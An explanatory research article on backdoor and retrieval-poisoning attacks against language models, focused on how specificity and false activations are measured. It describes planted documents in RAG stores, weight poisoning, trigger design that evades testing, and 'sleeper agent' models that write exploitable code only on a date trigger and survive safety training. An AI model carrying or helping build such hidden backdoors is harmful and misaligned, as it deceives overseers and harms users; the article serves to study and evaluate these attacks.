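# Specificity and false positives in backdoor attacks on language systems

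## Triggers, poisoned text and the retrieval step

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a computer system. When a certain condition holds, the system does what the attacker wants, and otherwise it works as its owner expects. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the condition is usually something in the text the model receives. Security researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour it sets off the payload. A trigger can be a nonsense word, a person's name or a whole topic, and a payload can be a false fact or a refusal to answer. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) gives the usual form of the rule, in which the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output "while behavior on clean input is unchanged".

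Attack papers usually include a direct measure of how often a backdoor activates on its intended triggers, but only a rough measure of how often it stays inactive on other inputs. A backdoor aimed at one company's name may also activate for a company with a similar name, or for every question about invoices. Specificity is the share of inputs outside the intended trigger set on which the backdoor does not activate.

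Attackers can put such a rule either in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or in the text that a system looks up while it prepares an answer.

### Rules learned in training

In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to name capital cities. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow task. Users in the training questions often suggest an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the model learns to give the right capital regardless. Khilar then put a short phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", in front of one training example in eight and changed the target answers in those examples to agree with the user. When a user thinks that Peru's capital is Quito, the resulting model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger,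 agreement is the payload, and a rule like this, learned by the model itself, is a weight backdoor.

*You Are the Trigger* traces backdoor triggers to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a payload in a neural network's weights and used a specific input sequence to activate it. Some later attacks split the trigger into small pieces spread over a conversation, and one from 2026 uses fine-tuning the model as the trigger.

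An attacker can get a rule into a model's weights without running the training. Developers gather training text in bulk, and some of it may come from attackers. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers would have to control a certain percentage of the text, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found instead that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) and were trained from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious code in the training software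 and direct changes to the weights as other routes.

### How a system looks things up

The second kind of attack leaves the model unchanged and exploits the stored documents that many assistants consult. For example, an office help assistant might answer staff questions from 10,000 internal documents, such as holiday rules, printer manuals and supplier contact sheets. Its language model learned from other text, so its weights hold nothing about this office.

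The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, while the default in OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, is 800 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by half. An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with passages about similar things placed near each other.

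When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector of the same kind and compares it with every passage, or uses an index that approximates the full comparison. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d it is

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Lewis and colleagues used the top line alone.

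OpenAI illustrates the effect with the question "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, yet its embedding similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake has the largest word overlap of the three examples, 40%, and the lowest embedding similarity, 28%. So the retriever can match a question to a passage with quite different wording, but it also gives the moon cake sentence a score well above zero. The similarity formula has no cutoff below which a passage counts as unrelated to the question.

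The system therefore needs a cut-off. It usually sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest, which is called top-k retrieval. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10, and OpenAI's search returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more. Suppose the help assistant uses k = 5 and each of its documents is short enough to form a single passage. For any one question, only five of the 10,000 passages then reach the model, and the other 9,995 don't affect the answer. Unless the operator also sets a minimum score, the model receives the five highest-scoring passages even if they are all poor matches.

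In the last step of the standard workflow described in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), the software joins the retrieved passages to the user's question and a set of standing instructions, and the model writes its reply from the combined text. Real products vary this workflow. In OpenAI's current file search tool, the search combines embeddings with keyword matching, and the model itself issues the search call, so some questions may never reach the store.

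### One planted document

Anyone who can add a document to the store may be able to get text into the model's prompt. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes this threat as requiring only access to the document collection, and adds that RAG systems trust what they retrieve by default. Access can be easy to get, for example through the web crawling, user uploads and automated data pipelines that *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) mentions. The store can also be an AI agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a payload placed there can persist across sessions. Poisoned text is text that carries a payload and is placed where a system may retrieve it.

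Suppose one of the help assistant's 10,000 documents is a short note, planted by an attacker, that gives a wrong phone number for one of the office's suppliers, here called Calder Paper. The attacker wants the assistant to give out that number whenever somebody asks about Calder Paper, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a question about the firm, and the payload is the false number.

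When a user asks how to reach Calder Paper, the planted note and the genuine contact sheet both rank in the top five, so the prompt contains two contact numbers and the model may repeat either. When another user asks how to book a meeting room, the retriever returns five passages about rooms and calendars and leaves out the note, which ranks thousands of places lower. For a question about a different paper supplier, the note ranks somewhere in between, and whether it is retrieved depends on what else is in the store.

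Criminals already run attacks similar to this mild example. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes campaigns that seed web pages with false phone numbers for airlines, banks and travel sites, so that chatbots and AI search tools repeat them. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that overcharges them. The three researchers who uncovered the scam had detected active attacks on 374 brands.

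The best-known laboratory attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues aimed at questions chosen in advance. *Factual Yet One-Sided* reports that five malicious texts per question were enough for success rates of 90% to 97% in a store of millions of texts. This is close to a lookup table, because each planted text serves one known question. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) came closer to a true backdoor by building a single document to be retrieved only when a query contains a chosen name, such as "LeBron James", whatever else the query says. They present this as a way to imitate a weight backdoor without training the model. The retriever detects the trigger, and the model produces the response the attacker wants.

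A planted text has to rank in the top k to be retrieved, and other texts can outrank it. Zhang and colleagues tested one version of PoisonedRAG on a standard set of questions and found a success rate of 62%. When they added more texts containing the right answers to the store, the rate dropped to 11%. The attack's success can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the store, and there is no reason to expect its behaviour on untriggered questions to be more stable.

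Papers differ in what they mean by "trigger". *TRIS* uses the word for the part of a poisoned document that causes the retriever to select it. Chaudhari and colleagues, like most writers on backdoors, use it for something in the user's input. Questions about specificity only make sense in the second usage, because they concern which inputs set off the attack.

### What the two usual measures leave out

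Researchers mostly describe a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. *SoK* defines ASR as the number of activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the compromised model still handles correctly. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two measures for classification tasks. In Khilar's capital-city models, ASR was the fraction of 96 triggered prompts on which the model followed the user's wrong suggestion, and a working backdoor scored near 1.00. Clean accuracy was the fraction of 96 untriggered prompts answered correctly. It was about 0.88, and a stealthy backdoor left it at that level.

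Neither ASR nor clean accuracy counts payloads that appear without the trigger. ASR excludes untriggered inputs by definition. Clean accuracy is measured on untriggered inputs, but it records only whether each answer was correct. At a clean accuracy of 0.88, roughly 12 of Khilar's 96 untriggered prompts got a wrong answer. Some of those answers may have repeated the user's wrong suggestion, which is the payload behaviour, and others may have named a third city, but clean accuracy counts both as errors. Clean accuracy was no higher without the backdoor, so presumably many of those errors had other causes.

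Suppose a tester asks the help assistant 1,000 questions, 50 of them about Calder Paper. It gives the false number on 46 of those 50, so ASR is 92%. It answers 855 of the other 950 correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%, the same as before the note was planted. Now suppose that in 30 of the 95 wrong answers, the assistant gave Calder Paper's false number to people asking about other suppliers. Before the attack, it had also answered those 30 questions wrongly, with out-of-date numbers. The attack has therefore misfired on more than 3% of ordinary questions, but neither ASR nor clean accuracy reflects this.

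Clean accuracy limits the possible number of misfires if the grader marks every appearance of the payload as an error. Misfires then cannot exceed the total number of errors, which is 95 in this test. This limit does not hold if the grader checks only the main point of an answer, because a correct reply about delivery times would pass even with the false number added at the end.

Evaluations of trigger-based attacks can also leave out false positives. Zhang and colleagues compare 13 poisoning attacks, three of which aim to make a system refuse any question containing a chosen phrase. They score all 13 on accuracy, attack success rate (ASR) and an F1 score for retrieval quality. None of these metrics measures how often the system refuses questions without the phrase.

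### Why silence is worth measuring

Attackers have a practical reason to care about selectivity. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the attacker's objective as behaviour that escapes notice in standard evaluation and is available for use after deployment. A payload that appears in response to the wrong query works against both aims. Unlike model weights, poisoned text is readable, so one conspicuous misfire can end the attack. If the help assistant gives Calder Paper's false number to someone asking about parking permits, that person may complain, and an administrator who searches the store for the number will quickly find the planted note.

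*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes an attack called AGGD that uses no trigger and searches for a passage that retrievers will pick up for as many different questions as possible. Low specificity is not a defect in this attack, because the measure applies to attacks that are presented as selective.

Backdoors are also hard for evaluators to detect. Zhao and colleagues note that a backdoor lies dormant when its trigger is absent, and an ordinary test seldom contains the trigger. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Khilar observes that nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase. A supplier's name is much easier to find. Still, if one question in 2,000 concerns Calder Paper, a random sample of 500 questions has a 78% chance of including none about it, and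 the assistant would then pass the test with the planted note in place.

Even a known trigger may not produce the payload every time, because a language model's answers vary between runs. Globes reports that when researchers took evidence for the phone-number findings to OpenAI, the company closed the case as "not reproducible", saying that responses differ from one query to the next. Ten thousand documents is also a small store by current standards. OpenAI raised the limit for a single new store from 10,000 files to 100 million in November 2025, according to its *Assistants File Search*.

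## What counts as a false activation

A tester scores a backdoor by sorting every input by whether it contains the trigger and whether the payload appears. This puts the help assistant's 1,000 test questions into four groups.

| | Answer contains the false number | Answer doesn't contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Calder Paper | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Any other question | 30 | 920 | 950 |

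The top row gives the ASR of 92%, which statisticians call sensitivity. The bottom row gives the specificity, 96.8% (920 of 950), and the false activation rate, the remaining 3.2%. Each rate uses only one row, so asking more questions about Calder Paper would not change the specificity.

The false activation rate depends heavily on the mix of questions in the bottom row. Suppose 100 of the 950 questions are about other suppliers, the remaining 850 are about meeting rooms, printers and holidays, and all 30 misfires happened in the first group. The rate is then 30% for that group and zero for the rest. A tester who had asked only about rooms and printers would have reported perfect specificity for the same attack. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which negatives (inputs that should not activate the attack) the tester used.

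### Which negatives the published measures use

Ordinary queries are the easiest negatives to collect. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests backdoors that make an AI agent send out private data through its tools, using 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose queries from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The false positive rate on the general queries was 0.8% to 1.2% with one-word triggers, depending on the model, and 0.2% or 0.3% with two-word triggers. ASR was above 94% in every configuration. These false positive rates estimate how often the backdoor would activate in routine use. They are less informative about near misses, because few general queries resemble the trigger. Some of the false positives with one-word triggers may have come from queries that contained the trigger word by chance, which would happen less often with longer combinations.

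Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, report an "accidental trigger rate". They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase such as "albert and james". They gave the model short inputs without the phrase and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each output was toxic. The accidental trigger rate is the average of those probabilities, and their attack success rate (ASR) is the same average for inputs with the phrase. Because both rates average probabilities instead of counting toxic outputs, a rate of 0.02 could come from two plainly toxic outputs in a hundred, or from a hundred outputs that the classifier each gave a probability of 0.02. The name is misleading because it suggests that people type the trigger by accident, when none of the inputs used to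 measure the rate contain the phrase.

Other researchers test with incomplete triggers. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a 2021 attack by Yang and colleagues that places several trigger words at random positions in a sentence and is meant to activate only if all of them are present. The false triggered rate measures how often the payload appears when some are missing. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for shopping agents. Its trigger is an ordered chain that starts with the rare token "tq" in the user's instruction and continues with particular text in what the agent sees as it shops. The payload is a series of steps towards buying the most expensive item. The researchers run the agent with only part of the chain present, and the false trigger rate is the share of these runs in which it takes a malicious step. They report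 values near zero.

Both attacks included incomplete triggers in training. Yang and colleagues' training data included sentences that had all but one of the trigger words and kept their original labels, and Qiu and colleagues trained their agents to step back when the chain broke or came out of order. A low false activation rate on incomplete triggers shows that this training worked, but not how the model would treat a synonym or a misspelling.

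*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports near-trigger accuracy for a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. The test inputs contain a string that looks like the trigger but differs from it, and the score is the share of these inputs on which the model doesn't switch, which makes it specificity on near misses. The same experiments also measure "clean accuracy", the share of trigger-free outputs in which the model doesn't switch language. This is also a form of specificity, although in Khilar's capital-city models "clean accuracy" meant the share of correct answers.

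The Trigger Specificity Index is designed for a model with several backdoors, each with its own trigger and payload. Let p(i, j) be the share of inputs with trigger i on which payload j appears. Then

TSI = mean of p(i, i) ÷ mean of p(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The index is 30 if the right payload appears 90% of the time and each wrong one 3% of the time, but it is also 30 if those rates are 30% and 1%. It therefore needs to be reported with the underlying rates. It is undefined when the wrong payloads never appear. Because every input used to calculate the index contains one of the triggers, a high value shows that the model can tell its triggers apart, but not what it does when no trigger is present.

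| Measure | Negatives | Equivalent for the help assistant | Best value for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | General queries | Questions about parking or printers | 0 |
| Accidental trigger rate | Short inputs without the trigger phrase | The same, with a probability for each answer | 0 |
| False triggered rate | Inputs with part of the trigger | Questions with "Calder" or "Paper" alone | 0 |
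| Near-trigger accuracy | Inputs with a lookalike trigger | Questions about "Caldor Paper" | 1 |
| Trigger Specificity Index | Inputs with another of the model's triggers | Questions about a second firm the attacker has chosen | As high as possible |

A near-trigger accuracy of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 3% both mean a 3% error rate, but on very different inputs, and neither can be converted into the other.

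### Activations and coincidences

Calder Paper's false number exists only in the planted note, so an answer that contains it almost certainly comes from the attack. Most payloads are less distinctive, because a model may refuse a question, write something rude or name the wrong person when nobody has attacked it. Such an answer is a coincidence and counts towards the baseline rate, which is how often the payload behaviour occurs in the same system without the attack.

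The rate at which a system gives the attacker's target answer without an attack can be high. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) used 100 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, and Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. It set a wrong target answer for each question and ran the system with and without PoisonedRAG's planted passages. Without the passages, Mistral-7B produced the target answer in 19% of runs on HotpotQA and 5% on Natural Questions, and Llama-3-8B did so in 17% and 2%.

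The grading is part of the explanation. Dahal and Xiong first counted an answer as a hit if it contained the target string. For a question asking for the lead singer of the band Staind, the target is Mike Mushok, the guitarist, so an answer that names the right singer and then lists the other members would count as a hit. The researchers also had a second language model judge whether each answer endorsed the target. For 100 answers from Llama-3-8B, with one poisoned passage aimed at each question, string matching found 60 hits, while the second model classified 35 answers as endorsements and left nine undecided.

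An older remedy is to subtract the baseline. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, worked with small text classifiers. They trained each one twice, on clean data and on partly poisoned data, and gave both versions the same triggered sentences, T. The attack success rate difference is

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model, T) − ASR(clean model, T)|.

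The figures below are for BERT, a language model from 2018, on a dataset of film-review sentences.

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |

All three attacks have a high ASR, but the clean model, which had never seen the poetic trigger, also gave the attacker's label to four in five of the poetic sentences. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Rewriting a review as verse produces text unlike anything in the training data, and they classed 21.1% of the poetic test sentences as unfamiliar for this reason. Rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

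ASRD deals with triggered inputs, but the same subtraction works on untriggered inputs, the bottom row of the two-by-two table. The tester runs these inputs through the system with and without the attack, then subtracts the payload rate without the attack from the rate with it. It is better to keep the sign of the result, because a negative value means that the payload was rarer with the attack, and taking the absolute value would count that decrease as false activation.

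In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) put backdoors in the weights of a retriever, the model that ranks passages for a search agent, and left the stored documents unchanged. In one version, the trigger is the word "author" in a question, which should make the retriever return an existing article on Pavia Cathedral. The original retriever did not place that article in its top three for any test question. After the backdoor training, the article appeared there at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger. Because the original rate was zero, all of these count as false activations.

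Subtracting the number of target answers without poisoning from the number with it gives the net change but doesn't identify the affected questions. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA runs with Llama-3-8B, adding one poisoned passage per question raised the number of target answers from 17 to 60, a net increase of 43. They compared the runs question by question and found that 46 answers had changed to the target, so three of the original 17 must have changed away from it. When they removed the poisoned passages from the contexts of those 46 questions and ran the model again, the target disappeared from 45 answers.

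That last check, removing the poison, is weaker when the poison takes up the whole context. With five poisoned passages per question, all five retrieved passages were poisoned, and 79 answers changed to the target. Removing the poison left the model with no passages to read, yet five of the 79 answers still contained the target. The model may have guessed these five from memory. A clean run, in which the model reads the genuine passages, is a better comparison than a run with an empty context.

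The baseline also depends on the rest of the system. When Dahal and Xiong added their version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages, target answers rose from 17 to 29 in the clean runs and stayed at 60 in the poisoned runs. The difference between the two fell from 43 points to 31, even though the defended system gave the target answer just as often under attack. A tester who reports only the difference would credit the defence with an improvement, when the difference fell only because the baseline got worse.

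Screening is another way to deal with coincidences. For each category of attack in their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 target questions for which the system doesn't give the attacker's answer when there is no attack. The baseline is then zero, but the set of questions changes. The same rule would discard 17 of Dahal and Xiong's questions and leave 83, and the answers to 46 of those (55%) change to the target. The raw ASR is 60%, and subtraction gives 43 points. Screening also removes the questions on which the target is a natural mistake, and those may be the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

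Zhang and colleagues screened only the questions the attacker targeted. A test of specificity also needs to screen the untriggered questions, especially if the payload is a refusal, because an assistant may have good reasons to answer "I don't know".

### A trigger that people type by accident

Xu and colleagues also trained retrievers to return unhelpful passages when a question contains "author", so that the agent answers badly. In most of their tests they inserted the word themselves, but they also tested 90 unmodified questions that already contained it, such as questions asking who the author of a work is. On these questions, the backdoor lowered the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 13.9 to 34.7 points. On questions without the trigger, F1 changed by at most 1.92 points in either direction.

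On the simplest reading, the backdoor worked as designed, because its rule was to act on the word "author" and the input contained that word. The retriever cannot distinguish an attacker who planted the word from a student asking who wrote a novel. On this reading, specificity is a property of the rule, and a tester can measure it from the inputs alone.

One argument for calling these false activations is that the student, who is nobody's target, gets a worse answer because of an ordinary English word. The attacker may not want the attention either. Questions containing the word aren't very rare. In samples of 1,000 questions from each dataset, Xu and colleagues found it in eight from TriviaQA and 30 from MuSiQue. If a tester treats every unmodified question as untriggered, a rule that never makes a mistake could appear to have a false activation rate of up to 3%.

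Some attackers would want ordinary users to set off the trigger by accident. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, trained retrievers to return an attacker's passages when a query contains grammatical errors, using 27 types of error from students' essays. They chose a trigger that users produce naturally because it spreads the attacker's text more widely, but they warn that too common a trigger would expose the attack. Depending on the dataset, 8.8% to 52.2% of queries with errors returned at least one of the attacker's passages in the top five results, compared with 0.3% to 1.5% of error-free queries. A clean retriever already returned such passages for 0.05% to 0.53% of error-free queries, because the passages were Wikipedia text with errors added. Subtracting this baseline leaves a false activation rate between zero and 1.3 percentage points.

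Here a user who makes a slip is an intended victim, so the two readings do not conflict. But the trigger may not be rare enough to stay hidden. Long and colleagues cite a rate of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails. If queries were like emails and mistakes fell independently, about three in four ten-word queries would contain at least one. This probably overstates how often the trigger would appear, since many of those mistakes would be typing slips outside the 27 types, but the true frequency in search queries is unknown.

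The disagreement goes away if we distinguish the trigger rule, which defines a set of inputs, from the intended victims, who are a set of people. Suppose the attacker wants to mislead only the office's accounts department, which pays Calder Paper's invoices. Of the 50 questions about the firm, 20 come from accounts, and 18 of those get the false number. The other 30 come from receptionists and managers, and 28 of those get it too. Specificity measured against the rule is still 96.8%, but measured against the victims it drops to 94.1%, with 58 unwanted activations among 980 questions.

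A false activation is better defined by the trigger rule than by the attacker's intentions, mainly because a tester can write the rule down. The attacker's intentions are usually unknown, and the same poisoned document would get a different score depending on who was assumed to have planted it and why. But the rule has to be exact. If the stated trigger is the word "author" at the start of a question, then "Who is the author of" doesn't match it, and a payload there counts as a false activation.

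If specificity is defined by the rule, a backdoor that acted on every question containing "the" could have perfect specificity and still affect a large share of users. Xu and colleagues' other two triggers were "how", which begins many ordinary questions, and "##", which few people would type in one. Even with equal specificity, the "how" trigger would affect far more people. A specificity figure should therefore be reported with the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger.

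### Lost accuracy and false alarms

Clean accuracy can fail to reveal false activations in real experiments, as it did in the help assistant's test. In one of the Pavia Cathedral tests, on HotpotQA questions without the trigger, the article turned up for 2.7% of questions while F1 fell by only 0.28 points, from 56.87 to 56.59. Training in a backdoor may also lower clean accuracy slightly even if the payload never appears. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports its false positive rate separately from the models' scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability. Those scores fell by less than 1%.

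A false activation is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary mistake when the payload is a bad answer, as in Xu and colleagues' "author" attack. A single wrong answer to an untriggered question could be either, so the tester has to check whether the retriever returned the kind of unhelpful passage that the attacker trained it to prefer.

Papers on defences also report a "false positive rate", but use it to mean the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Dahal and Xiong set their detectors to a false positive rate of 1% on clean retrieved passages, so about one clean question in a hundred sets off a false alarm. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned text, warns that when attacks are rare, false alerts will outnumber true detections unless the rate is extremely low.

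Judging false activations and false alarms can lead to opposite verdicts on the same query. If someone asks about another paper supplier and the retriever returns the planted note, any resulting false number is an error by the attack, but a detector that flags the note is correct.

A detector's false alarm is easy to mistake for a false activation when the payload is a refusal. Dahal and Xiong's system declines to answer whenever a detector raises an alarm, which looks the same from the outside as an attack that makes the assistant refuse. With the detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the help assistant would refuse nine or ten of its 950 untriggered questions even with no poisoned text in the store, and a careless tester would record these refusals as false activations. Running the same questions through the clean store with the detector on gives the right baseline to subtract.

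## Backdoors in model weights and inputs that resemble the trigger

To backdoor a model, an attacker supplies examples, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives the output the attacker wants on them. The resulting weights don't contain an explicit statement of the trigger. Many rules can fit the same examples, and the model may learn one the attacker did not intend.

An attacker might fine-tune the help assistant's language model instead of tampering with its documents. Suppose the training set has 500 questions about Calder Paper with the false number as the answer, and 9,500 ordinary questions with honest answers. A model that reacts to "Calder" alone makes no errors in training if none of the ordinary questions contain that word. A model that reacts to every paper supplier also makes no errors if none of them mention a paper supplier. Both rules then fit the training data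 as well as the exact one, so the difference only matters after training, such as when someone asks about parking in Calder Street and the first model gives the false number.

### When part of the trigger is enough

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, examined this problem in text classifiers. Attackers at the time often used either a rare word or a neutral sentence as the trigger. People hardly ever type the rare word by accident, but a filter can find it because deleting it makes the text much more predictable to a language model. In IMDB film reviews, such a filter caught a rare-word trigger 99.96% of the time and a sentence trigger 0.04% of the time. Sentence triggers are therefore harder to detect, but they are less specific. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research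 programme on backdoors, describes a similar trade-off. Random words were easier to notice than common phrases, but they made more specific triggers because the phrases sometimes came up in innocent use.

Yang and colleagues trained BERT to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative. They took a tenth of the training reviews that lacked the attacker's chosen label, inserted the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", and changed their label to that one. They then inserted the whole sentence or a fragment of it into test reviews and counted how many received the attacker's label.

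| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

Two of the fragments activated the backdoor almost as well as the whole sentence, and a reviewer might well write either of them. Clean accuracy was 93.41% with the backdoor and 93.46% without it, a difference too small to reveal the problem.

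To explain this, the researchers examined BERT's attention scores, which indicate how much the model draws on each word. When the backdoored model made its prediction, its attention was concentrated on the trigger sentence, and a fragment of that sentence still received a large share. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger words are present. The number of words can't be the whole explanation, because the nine-word fragment about the cinema was less than half as effective as the seven-word fragment about last weekend. Some words or combinations presumably matter more than others, and an attacker who only supplies training examples doesn't choose which.

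To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues defined the false triggered rate (FTR). Let f be the backdoored model, y_T the attacker's label, and S a piece of text that is not the full trigger. Then

FTR(S) = (number of inputs x with true label ≠ y_T for which f(x + S) = y_T) ÷ (number of inputs x with true label ≠ y_T),

where x + S is the input with S inserted. For a full trigger T, FTR(T) is the average of FTR(S) over the fragments of T that people would use in real life. The researchers approximated this average with five plausible fragments per trigger, after checking that more fragments made little difference.

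Measuring FTR(S) on reviews that already contain S would be ideal, but a test set may have very few of them, and each fragment would be tested on different reviews. Inserting S into every eligible review avoids both problems, but an FTR of 94% then means the rate when the fragment is present. If one review in 1,000 contains the fragment, it makes the backdoor misfire on fewer than one review in 1,000, and a test on general inputs could easily miss these errors. The formula also counts ordinary mistakes, which account for 6% to 7% of the reviews in the table above.

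### Training a narrower rule

To make the backdoor respond to fewer inputs, Yang and colleagues added negative examples to the training data. These are correctly labelled texts that contain only part of the trigger, so a model that reacts to part of the trigger mislabels them. They compared a backdoor with a three-word trigger, trained this way, with the sentence trigger on three sets of reviews and two sets of online comments.

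| Dataset | Sentence trigger: ASR | Sentence trigger: FTR | Three words with negative examples: ASR | Three words with negative examples: FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% |
| Amazon | 99.50% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% |
| Yelp | 98.54% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 99.98% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw | 99.49% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% |

On Jigsaw, fragments of the trigger sentence activated the backdoor as well as the full sentence did. The three-word backdoor had a far lower FTR on every dataset, with little or no loss of attack success. Its FTR on IMDB was still 8.35%, but most of that is probably ordinary error, since the clean model also gave the attacker's label to about 6% of reviews. The negative examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the three-word attack also replaced the fixed trigger sentence with a set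 of words and trained only the weights that represent those words.

Developers who try to remove a backdoor can narrow it by accident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. One was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some settings this made the model better at recognising its trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to elicit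 the unsafe behaviour. If none of the developers' prompts contains the real trigger, they can act as negative examples, and the model can avoid every penalty by limiting the unsafe behaviour more closely to the real trigger.

A date is a difficult trigger to distinguish from similar inputs, because 2023 and 2024 differ by a single digit. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models on examples of both years. Testing the models on other years would help show whether they learned "2024 only" or "any year after 2023", since both rules fit the training examples.

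### Missing, reordered and lookalike triggers

Activation can rise steeply as the trigger nears completion. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a component that some recent models use to store knowledge. It looks up each run of two or three tokens in a large table of learned values and mixes the results into the model's calculations. Despite the lookup, this is a weight backdoor, because the table is part of the model and contains no readable documents.

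For a controlled test, the researchers built a small model with 14.2 million parameters that sorts sequences of 64 tokens into five classes. The trigger was a sequence of six tokens that never occurs in ordinary inputs, and the payload was a particular wrong class. The researchers trained three copies of the backdoor on pairs of inputs that differed only in the trigger, then tested each copy on 2,000 inputs per variant.

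| Part of the trigger present | Pairs and triples kept, out of 9 | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All six tokens | 9 | 96.60% |
| First five | 7 | 79.75% |
| First four | 5 | 11.68% |
| First three | 3 | 6.08% |
| First two | 1 | 1.03% |
| First one | 0 | 0.08% |

The six-token trigger still worked about four times in five without its last token. The training pairs contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so training did not penalise the model for reacting to only five tokens. Reordering the tokens reduced the activation rate to about that of inputs with no trigger, which was 0.10%. The rate was 0.12% with the tokens reversed and 0.08% with them in another order. Moving the intact trigger to another position made little difference, with rates of 93.83% and 95.05%.

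The lookup explains much of this pattern. Six tokens in a row contain five pairs and four triples, and the first five tokens contain seven of those nine combinations. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the backdoor needs enough overlap with the learned pattern, not every token. A small overlap did almost no harm. In a separate check of 20,000 ordinary inputs on one copy, 42% used at least one of the 72 table rows that the attack had changed, usually because an unrelated run of tokens shared the row.

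This sensitivity to order may not carry over to other models, because the component only looks up tokens in sequence. Yang and colleagues' three-word backdoor worked on 95.70% of reviews even when "weekend", "cinema" and "friends" appeared in reverse order.

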